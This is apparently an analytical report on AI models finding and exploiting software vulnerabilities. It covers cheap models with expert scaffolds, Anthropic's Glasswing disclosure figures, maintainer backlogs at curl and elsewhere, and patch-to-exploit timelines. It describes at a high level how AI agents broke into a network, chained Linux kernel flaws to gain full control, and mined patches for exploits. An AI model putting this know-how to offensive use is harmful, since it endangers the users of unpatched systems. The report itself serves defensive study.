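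If Anthropic's account is right, the 12-hour figure excludes several days of failure. A person may also have made the crucial decision to try the suppliers' software instead, and the press accounts don't describe how closely people guided the agents. Nobody has publicly named the products or the flaws, which makes it hard to judge how difficult the attack was.

The case still weakens the idea that live networks are safe from agents. Anthropic cut off the intruders, as Heelan's argument would predict, but by then the agents had reached salary data and internal messages. A thief who only wants to copy data once may not mind getting caught afterwards, but a spy who wants to stay for a year has to avoid notice the whole time. Cathedral was an authorised tester and had less reason to hide than either, so the test is weak evidence of how well agents can hide.

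### What people without security training can do

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find vulnerabilities that would let an outsider run commands on a machine, and woke up to a complete, working exploit. This is direct evidence that people without specialist training can get such results.

It is also an anecdote, since Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers tried, which programs they chose or how many overnight attempts failed. The engineers build software for a living and worked alongside the team that developed the search method. Their success shows that security training isn't always necessary, but without a comparison with professionals on the same targets, it doesn't show how much training still helps.

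Outsiders also face obstacles that the engineers didn't. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, and OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt Yang and colleagues made with Astra, even though they were testing isolated copies of software with known flaws. A beginner may therefore have to use a weaker model and make up for it with a scaffold that an expert wrote.

### Cheap models with expert-built scaffolds

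In April 2026 the security company AISLE argued in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that such a scaffold matters more than the model. Fort tested small, cheap, openly available models on the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that a company's lasting advantage comes from the expertise built into its whole system.

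However, the test skipped a large part of the work. The essay *are mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the small models received the relevant code, a description of the vulnerability and hints. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the models caught the real flaw in all 18 cases but also raised false alarms in 12 of 18. At that rate, a program with 9,000 sound functions would produce 6,000 false alarms for someone to check.

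Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, measured how much isolating the code helps. Its *Needles and haystacks* describes eight tests per model on the OpenBSD bug. When the models had to examine the whole file, none gave a completely correct answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the bug every time. When they examined one function at a time, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the faulty function in at least seven of eight tests, though they usually named only two of the three conditions needed to trigger the bug.

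AISLE followed its first test with a larger one, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which tried ten inexpensive models on 95 published vulnerabilities from eight projects, including OpenSSL. The models were told which files to examine, usually about 900 lines in total, but not what was wrong with them. After four passes, the best model had found 65 of the 95. Using different models was better value than repeating one. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four passes of the best model cost $128.

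The results varied greatly by programming language. At least one model found each of the 24 JavaScript flaws, but the best model found only 28 of the 45 in C, the language in which most operating systems are written. Simecek and colleagues call the list of files "a substantial localization oracle", meaning that it gave the models much of the answer. They also chose only flaws that AISLE's own system had already found, which leaves out any that such systems tend to miss. They didn't test the strongest models, so the study can't show that cheap ones match them.

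Finding new flaws is a better test, because nobody can tell the model where to look. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher whose workflow found new zero-days using Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an openly available Chinese model. The workflow also reproduced some of the findings that made Mythos Preview famous. This shows that a good workflow can find new flaws with models anyone can use, but it doesn't show how many more a stronger model would have found.

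Galea Curmi and Wilde come closest to answering that in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026). They had four models search a program in commercial use whose flaws weren't yet public. They first gave the models a simple request to look for vulnerabilities, then a detailed prompt with advice on types of flaw and common false alarms, along with an automatically generated map of how the program's functions connect. They scored the confirmed findings by severity and averaged two runs.

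The detailed prompt and map raised the score by 86 percent for Gemma 4, a small open model, and by 36 percent for GLM 5.1. The gain was 20 percent for Composer 2.5, a strong but inexpensive model, and only 2 percent for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four. The 2 percent gain could be due to chance, although GPT-5.5 did make fewer false reports with the prompt and map.

Expert guidance helped weak models a great deal but barely helped the strongest one. This counts against the prediction of Ptacek's friend that the future belongs to people with expert analysis tools, and it fits Sutton's observation that the benefits of built-in knowledge level off. But the result comes from one program, in which the agents examined about 150 files, and GPT-5.5 may have had little left to find there. Better tools might still help with a larger or better-defended target.

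A strong model isn't always worth its price either. Galea Curmi and Wilde also compared 24 combinations of models and agent software on the same program. Some models found about as much as the most advanced ones for roughly a tenth of the cost. The best combination found 60 percent of the 265 confirmed flaws in its two runs, and 14 percent of the flaws turned up with only one model. Someone using several cheap models on a modest budget could therefore find flaws that a richer user of one expensive model would miss.

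### Expertise that people supply only once

An expert can write a scaffold once, and other people can run it as often as they like. Suppose the scaffold takes 1,000 hours to build, and an expert needs two hours to check each finding. With 100 findings, the human work comes to 12 hours per finding. With 10,000, it falls to 2.1 hours, nearly all of it checking. AISLE's claim that good results depend on expertise is therefore compatible with Heelan's claim that tokens will limit how much an organisation achieves. But if nobody can automate the checking, the number of experts will remain a limit too.

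Models let even more people use experts' knowledge, because they have learned from decades of researchers' published work. Knowledge of a single application's rules is less widely reusable. Once someone has written down who may create keys in Graylog, every later search of Graylog can use that rule, but a search of a hospital's own booking system can't. Someone has to explain that system's rules separately, which is difficult if the people who designed it have left.

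Models are least likely to have the knowledge that specialists never published, as the most skilled researcher Ptacek knows pointed out. Ptacek thinks most exploit development isn't new science. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he estimates that researchers have spent 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles". Besides occasional deep insight, he says, the work takes determination, luck, ordinary programming skill and knowledge of what others have published. Agents already have much of this, and they don't get bored.

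There is a little evidence that agents can also find unpublished techniques. In the hardest QuickJS scenario, GPT-5.2 used an undocumented method that Heelan suspects some professional exploit writers already know. If they do and have never published it, the agent worked out for itself the kind of technique that, according to the objection, may remain with people. This is one case on a small program, so it doesn't show how often agents will do this. Secret techniques are probably most useful against phones and browsers, whose makers have spent years blocking the known ones. An attacker breaking into an old printer or router will rarely need them.

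## From reported vulnerabilities to fixes

A vulnerability stays open until someone changes the code, which still takes people's time. The best public record of how far repairs lag behind discoveries comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. The company gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

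The partners mostly search their own software and publish little about the results. Anthropic searches open-source software and publishes running totals, so outsiders can follow its findings from discovery to patch. As early as May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that verifying, reporting and patching vulnerabilities had replaced finding them as the limit on progress in software security.

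### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software, up to 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported after this review | 1,862 | The firms and Anthropic |
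| Reported without this review | 3,225 | Anthropic |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has found, before anyone has checked it. To triage a candidate, the outside firms reproduce the problem to confirm it is real, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had done this for about one candidate in six.

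Many confirmed findings still haven't reached a maintainer. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says many more are real bugs it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. The 3,225 findings in the other group went to maintainers without the firms' review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

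A maintainer who receives a report has to understand it, decide whether the flaw matters in practice, write and test a change, and release a new version. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug at two weeks, and some maintainers had already asked it to send reports more slowly. Finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details.

The 629 patches cover about 12 percent of the reported findings and less than 2 percent of the candidates. Nobody had told maintainers about roughly 28,000 of the 37,000 unpatched candidates, which had received neither an outside review nor a direct report. Some of these are probably false or duplicates, but anyone who independently finds a real one can still exploit it.

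### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is much more critical of the project. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity called the result "a staggering failure" after counting 217 fixes, 419 withdrawn findings and about 1,650 duplicates.

Garrity took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Each of its 7,349 entries starts as a cryptographic fingerprint, which lets Anthropic later prove what it had found without revealing it now. VulnCheck describes all 7,349 as public, but many show little more than the fingerprint and a severity rating. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, 217 of the 629 patched findings are marked "fixed"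 in the ledger.

Part of the gap is probably due to delay, because Anthropic names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends, usually about 45 days after a patch. But the delay can't easily explain all of it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found the same mismatch in early September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202 fixes. Most of those 421 should have appeared as fixed by November, but the ledger had gained only 15 fixes by then. Slow updates to the ledger may account for the rest of the gap.

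The lower figure almost certainly undercounts repairs. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The higher figure is also uncertain, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them, and Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some of these patches.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding of the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If other people already knew about the bug, Anthropic lists the finding as withdrawn. By that definition, the jump from 2 duplicates to 1,670 reflects Anthropic finding the same bugs more than once. Garrity took the jump as proof of his September warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. Better evidence for his warning is that maintainers had already patched 18 of the published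 findings before Anthropic reported them.

Duplicates still took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had sent many of them out before noticing. According to KIberblick, Anthropic had sent maintainers almost 5,000 unreviewed reports by early October. A month later the total was 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Roughly a third of the unreviewed reports were therefore probably duplicates or had to be withdrawn. The candidates nobody has checked may contain a similar share of duplicates.

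Garrity also doubts Anthropic's "true positive" rate, which rose from 91.4 to 94.2 percent while the number of duplicates grew. Both could rise together because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms that the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it. A bug also counts if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. The high rate therefore means that few of Claude's reviewed findings were false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many a maintainer would consider worth fixing. The reviewed findings also aren't a random sample, since Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones.

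These totals exclude the private work of Glasswing's partners. If Microsoft finds and quietly fixes a flaw in its own code, neither the finding nor the fix appears on Anthropic's dashboard. The private part of the project seems larger than the public part. In the first month, the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs of all kinds. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a short summary of a Reuters story, gives a total of over 100,000 vulnerabilities for April to July.

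Some of the private repairs went quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview. But large companies have backlogs too. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes a mid-May meeting at which dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers discussed the project while the company raced to fix its own flaws. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of Glasswing's findings has been fixed without the partners' figures.

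### A queue that grows

Whenever reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, the backlog grows. If a reports arrive each week, maintainers settle r of them, and B₀ reports are waiting at the start, the backlog after t weeks is

B(t) = B₀ + (a − r)t

A project that receives 12 reports a week and settles 10 will have 104 waiting after a year. Faster searching increases the number of reports the project receives each week, but not the number it settles.

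Waiting times grow long even before reports arrive faster than a team can settle them. In a simple queueing model, where reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to settle, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(r − a) weeks, where r is the number of reports the team can settle per week and a is the number that arrive. If a team can settle ten reports a week, the average is about a day and a half when five arrive each week, one week when nine arrive, and ten weeks when 9.9 arrive. A project that seemed to be keeping up can therefore fall far behind after a small increase in reports.

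Anthropic's figures show how differently the two ends of the process have grown.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Each week between May and September, Anthropic's models added about 200 candidate vulnerabilities and maintainers released about 21 patches. From September to November, the weekly number of new candidates rose more than sevenfold, to about 1,500, while the number of patches rose by only about a quarter, to about 26.

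Most of the new candidates are waiting for a reviewer, though, so the reports maintainers have received are a better measure of their backlog. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reported findings on the day the dashboard opened in May, of which 1,499 had no patch. By November, the number without a patch had risen to 4,458. At 26 patches a week, maintainers would need more than three years to clear them, even if Anthropic sent no new reports.

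That estimate is pessimistic in some respects. The patch count leaves out reports that maintainers settle by rejecting them. The 5,087 reports are also spread over 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, and those projects can work in parallel. But maintainers also get reports from many senders besides Anthropic. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. By March, some were getting hundreds at once.

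One of the best-documented queues of vulnerability reports belongs to curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that three or four reports came in each week and a security team of seven assessed them. Most didn't describe a security problem, and the team could dismiss them quickly. In October 2026, about ten new reports arrived every day over a weekend and the days that followed, Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

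Suppose one person needs half a working day to assess a report. At the old rate, the team would have spent less than two person-days a week assessing reports. At ten reports a day, it would spend 35, which is the full working week of all seven people.

Better reports can add to maintainers' workload, because a maintainer can discard an invented bug after a few minutes but has to study an accurate report before deciding how much it matters. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg said that each issue takes hours to days, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. Several people often run the same tools on curl and report the same bug. People who object to AI have urged Stenberg to ignore AI-generated reports, but he replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they are typically correct, and that pretending otherwise would leave curl's users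 vulnerable.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the "avalanche" of reports had overloaded all the key maintainers. Public reporting lets volunteers help assess the reports and may reduce duplicates. Attackers can read the reports too, so curl still handles high and critical vulnerabilities in private. In recent years, more than 90 percent of submissions fell below high severity.

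A team that can't fix every reported flaw should start with the most serious ones, but it can't rely on Claude's ratings to identify them. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent, according to Garrity. In May, Claude had rated only 27 percent of all candidates high or critical, but Anthropic reported the worst ones first. Outside reviewers had checked some of the candidates rated high or critical by then, and agreed with the rating in only 62 percent of those cases. If nearly every report a maintainer receives has a high rating, the rating gives little help in deciding which to fix first.

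### Reports that nobody has reviewed

By October, Anthropic had more candidate vulnerabilities than its outside firms could handle. According to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates. It therefore started OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project regularly and sends the results to the maintainers without human review.

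Anthropic acknowledges that the service removes one queue by moving its work to maintainers. It intends the scanner for projects that already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports, and it lets them pause the reports or leave the service. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that unreviewed findings don't carry the usual 90-day deadline. Maintainers can also tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity.

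In early checks, professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings that the scanner made in 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the model's raw output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once.

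At curl, the scanner did much worse by one measure and almost as well by another. On 5 November, the maintainers received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. VulnCheck's criticism cites an interim count of the 34 reports published by then, of which curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg later gave the verdict on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

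| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11 percent of the reports were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, but 91 percent identified a real problem in the code. That 91 percent is close to Anthropic's 94.2 percent for the findings its outside firms reviewed. Calling most of these reports "rejected" is therefore misleading. As Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), the team also gives the verdict "none" to flaws whose security risk is too small to count as low severity, and treats them as ordinary bugs.

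Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but far too often classify bugs as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80 percent of this batch, compared with about 43 percent of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026. Curl now applies a somewhat stricter standard, which explains part of the difference. Experts have also examined its code unusually closely, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find.

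The team spent days assessing even the ordinary bugs and complained that the reports were much too long. Thirteen days after the email, it had dealt with all but eleven of the bugs, so a well-run project can handle a batch like this. But most of the bugs were theoretical problems that no user had ever run into, and Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

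### Whether AI-written patches help

A report that comes with a correct patch should save a maintainer time. Several of curl's 45 reports included patches that were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. The one report that was completely wrong recommended replacing curl's safe code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

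An agent can check an exploit much more easily than a patch. To test a patch for a memory-safety error, it can run the crashing input again and see whether the program still crashes, but a bad patch can pass that test. The FFmpeg error, for example, occurred only in video frames with an enormous number of slices. A patch that rejected every frame with more than ten slices would stop the crash but also reject some valid videos. The crash would also stop if the patch blocked only the agent's test video, but the vulnerability would remain. The project's own tests catch some of these mistakes, and a maintainer who knows the code has to look for the rest.

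The share of patches that maintainers accept is a rough measure of patch quality. Trail of Bits, a security company that reports bugs found with AI and supplies fixes for them, lists 2,036 potential bugs that it has reported in 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them, fixes for another 213 are awaiting a decision, and the other 1,357 have no fix listed. Maintainers have therefore accepted at most 69 percent of the proposed fixes, and a smaller share if they rejected any. The figures don't separate patches that a model wrote alone from those that an engineer corrected first.

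Companies fix vulnerabilities in their own code much faster. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies being able to change their own code immediately, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. The flaws in customers' code may also have been simpler, and the count doesn't show how many patches were correct. Still, the comparison suggests that finding someone with the time and authority to accept a patch is often harder than writing it.

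Careless patches can create their own backlog of work for reviewers. In October, Stenberg described a steep rise in code changes that people had made with AI. Their quality varied, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had written. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI. OpenAI's 948 patches for the Linux kernel show that a model can produce fixes in bulk, but projects need people to review the fixes they receive.

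### Fewer reports, checked by people

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft took the opposite approach to Anthropic's scanner. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The six projects included ImageMagick, which processes images, and Netty, which many Java programs use for network connections.

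A Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining problems and worked out how to fix them before anyone contacted a maintainer. The manual checking took about two days per project, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A maintainer of ImageMagick said just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

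By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, or 56 percent, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's reported findings. The comparison favours the pilot, because all six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund and their maintainers had agreed to take part. KIberblick, which also runs a small AI search for vulnerabilities, says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 findings it reported to 15 projects, each of which it checked before reporting. KIberblick has an interest in reporting a high rate, but both cases suggest that maintainers can fix a large share of the vulnerabilities they receive when someone else has checked them first.

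This method is hard to scale. At two days per project, one team like Microsoft's would need more than five years to cover the 680 projects that have received Anthropic's reports, and by then the code would have changed. If filtering discarded any real findings, those flaws also stay open and nobody has told the maintainers about them.

Maintainers disagree about which step is slowest. Stenberg finds that a fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, so for curl the assessment takes most of the time. A Netty maintainer in the pilot said that the hard part is making the repairs, which depend entirely on maintainers' limited time. Both steps need people who know the program well, and using more computing power for the search doesn't increase their number.

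A fix in a project's code doesn't protect anyone until it reaches a version that people can install. Maintainers had fixed 55 vulnerabilities in the pilot, but only 14 of those fixes had appeared in an official release by mid-November.

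## What happens between a published patch and its installation

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released patches for two flaws that let outsiders run commands on a server without logging in. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected package and how to tell that the update had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Widespread attacker activity began shortly after the release, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

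### What a patch gives away

A patch changes the flawed code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where to look. Carlini and colleagues describe an example in the part of the Linux kernel that stores sets of network addresses. The kernel rounded an address down to the start of its block and checked that the result wasn't above the permitted range, but never checked whether it was below. A patch that adds the missing check shows an attacker which addresses the old version handles wrongly.

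A published patch saves the attacker much of the search. In Lu and Chen's experiment, the agents used the largest share of their tokens to find and understand the relevant code, and a patch does part of that work. Makers of commercial software usually keep the source code private, so attackers have to compare the compiled programs from before and after the patch. AI models make that easier too. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can turn a compiled program back into plausible source code.

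Once a patch is published, an attacker has to work out what triggers the flaw, write an exploit and find machines without the patch. An AI agent can attempt the first two repeatedly on its own copy of the old version. An administrator has to find out which machines run the software, test the update with the programs that depend on it, agree on a time when the service can be down, install the update and restart. Agents can help find the machines and test the update, but a hospital, for example, still has to wait for a quiet hour to restart its records system.

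### Exploits written from known flaws

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could do the attacker's part. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known memory-safety flaws in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025, and asked it to pick the ones that looked exploitable. It picked 40 and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, using other flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded without human help, so at least 21 of the 100 flaws led to working exploits.

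The researchers published two of the exploits. One used the flaw in the address range. An automated tester had labelled this flaw as only letting an attacker read forbidden memory, because the read was the first error it detected. The flaw also let an attacker change single bits of memory, and the model used that to build its exploit. The work took half a day and cost under $1,000. An administrator who relied on the label would have given this patch too low a priority.

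The other exploit started from a flaw that revealed one byte of memory at a time. The model chained it with a second flaw, which kernel developers had fixed separately, so the attack works only on a machine that lacks both patches. Writing the exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say that such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

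The researchers chose the two exploits that best showed what the model could do, so these prices aren't averages. Both exploits need a permission that ordinary users lack on most hardened machines, and a kernel built with different settings would probably break them. The attacker must also already have an account on the machine.

The model may have seen some of these flaws in training, and in a few cases it referred to already published exploit guides. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws, but they couldn't publish most of those at the time. OpenAI's later test is better evidence, because GPT-6 Astra still exploited some Chrome flaws that became public after its training ended, though it did much worse on these than on older ones.

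Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench provides some evidence from outside the AI companies. Its agents also started from patches, and only one of the publicly available models got as far as running its own code. In May 2026, then, few attackers could have bought the ability to turn a browser patch into a full exploit.

Counts of published exploits are weaker evidence. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025, and the share of new vulnerabilities with an exploit in the same year rose by 16.5 percent. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading, so defenders who treat every published exploit as an emergency will waste some time.

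### How soon attackers use a vulnerability

Published figures for "time to exploit" seem to contradict each other. Google's threat researchers put the average at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports a fall from 745 days to 44.

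Google's figure is a mean, so a few flaws that attackers exploited long before the patch can pull it below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 180 days before it, the mean is −9 days and the median is ten days. An administrator who patched quickly could have stopped nine of the ten.

VulnCheck also measures from a different point, the day the CVE entry appears, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. That day can be later than the patch. The Apache ActiveMQ patch came out eight days before its CVE entry, so an attack in between would have counted as exploitation before publication, even though administrators could already have installed the fix. The measured period ends at the earliest evidence of exploitation, which may come well after the first attack and later still than the first working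 exploit. The data also leave out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly found to be exploited was only 1.4 percent of the number of CVE entries published.

The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days may not mean that attackers have sped up. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 38 percent of the flaws before publication or within 31 days after it in 2025, and 39 percent in the first half of 2026. The share first exploited more than a year after publication changed more, falling from 36 to 30 percent. One possible reason is that far more flaws are new. CVE entries rose by 45 percent from one half-year to the next, and a larger supply of new flaws would lower the median even if attackers worked at the same speed.

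Garrity also counted how many newly published flaws attackers exploited within 31 days. He found roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. He cautions that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late.

Most of the fall in Google's average had also happened by 2024, before agents could do work like Anthropic's kernel test. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Its investigators found that exploits were the most common way in, accounting for 32 percent of intrusions.

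Faster patching can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch is available; it can only limit how long they keep working. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

### How long organisations take to patch

According to CPO Magazine's summary of Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations patched 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days.

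Organisations left most of the flaws on the list unpatched, so the 43-day median can't cover all of them and presumably describes only those they patched. In that case, they had patched about 13 percent of the listed flaws after 43 days, half of the 26 percent they patched in total.

The number of such flaws that organisations faced also rose by 50 percent. An organisation that used to face 100 of them and patch 38 would now face 150 and patch 39. Much like maintainers, organisations therefore seem to be patching about as many flaws as before while their workload grows.

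*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion anonymised repair records, covering four annual reports, that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. The records cover only flaws on CISA's list, which organisations have the strongest reason to fix, so other flaws probably stay open longer. They also leave out forgotten servers that nobody scans. CISA's list is itself far from complete. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys, where attackers exploited 61 of the flaws in Garrity's half-year count. Only 12 of those 61 were on the list.

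### Working out the exposure

A machine's exposure is the time from the first working exploit to the installation of the patch. If X is the day on which someone first has a working exploit and I is the day on which the owner installs the patch, then

E = I − X

and E is zero if the patch comes first. Both days count from the release of the patch, so X is negative for a zero-day. The table gives the exposure in days for several combinations. Seven days before the patch is Google's average, one day roughly matches Anthropic's kernel test, 14 days falls within the range for a skilled person, and 80 days is VulnCheck's median. Of the installation times, 43 days is Verizon's median, and the other two are deadlines for US government agencies.

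| First working exploit | Installed on day 3 | Installed on day 14 | Installed on day 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the patch | 10 | 21 | 50 |
| 1 day after | 2 | 13 | 42 |
| 14 days after | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 80 days after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the time to write an exploit drops from two weeks to a day, an organisation that patches after 43 days goes from 29 days of exposure to 42. An organisation that patches after two weeks, which used to be fast enough, goes from no exposure to 13 days.

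VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers were first found to be using in the first half of 2026. Of these, 116 had been exploited by the day of publication and another 75 within the following 31 days. An organisation that ran all the affected software and patched everything on day 43 would have been too late for at least 191 of them, or 39 percent. Patching on day 3 would still have been too late for the first 116, but would have closed them 40 days sooner.

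The calculation assumes that the patch and the CVE entry appear on the same day. It also uses the date of the first known attack instead of the first working exploit, so the real period of exposure is probably longer. Exposure doesn't always lead to a break-in, because most organisations run only a few of the affected products and an attacker still has to choose to target them.

### Fixes missing from the version people run

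Administrators can only install a fix that is in a release. Many projects keep a development version, where programmers make all changes, alongside one or more older releases that most people run. Someone has to copy each security fix from the development version into every supported release, which is called backporting. The PHP project did this in October, releasing corrected versions of 8.5, 8.4, 8.3 and 8.2 together. If nobody copies the fix, the project has a backport gap, in which the fix is public but the release is still vulnerable.

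Roi Nisimi of Orca Security told Bressers (2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*) why security fixes don't always get backported, or copied to older supported releases. The maintainers usually know they are fixing a vulnerability, and their note on the change often cites the official security warning. But backporting is largely manual, because only the maintainers know which releases they still support, and small teams concentrate on new features. Some projects have a label that should start the copying automatically, but nobody applies it or the automation fails.

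Attackers can see both the flaw and the repair in a project's public history before the fix reaches a release. Nisimi scans automatically for fixes that haven't been released and says his results are "in the thousands". He works for a security vendor, and his spoken figure doesn't show how many of these flaws an attacker could exploit. Still, agents are well suited to the search, since it only requires comparing each fix with the code in the latest release. Bressers says the search used to be very hard and is now very easy.

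Even a project that copies every fix gives attackers time if it publishes the change before the release. Suppose a fix becomes public today, the release follows 30 days later and an organisation takes another 43 days to install it. An attacker who writes an exploit on the first day has 72 days to use it, and for the first 30 days even a careful administrator has nothing to install. Maintainers sometimes describe a security fix vaguely to avoid attracting attention, but that offers little protection against an agent that reads every change.

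### Shorter deadlines and the risk of broken systems

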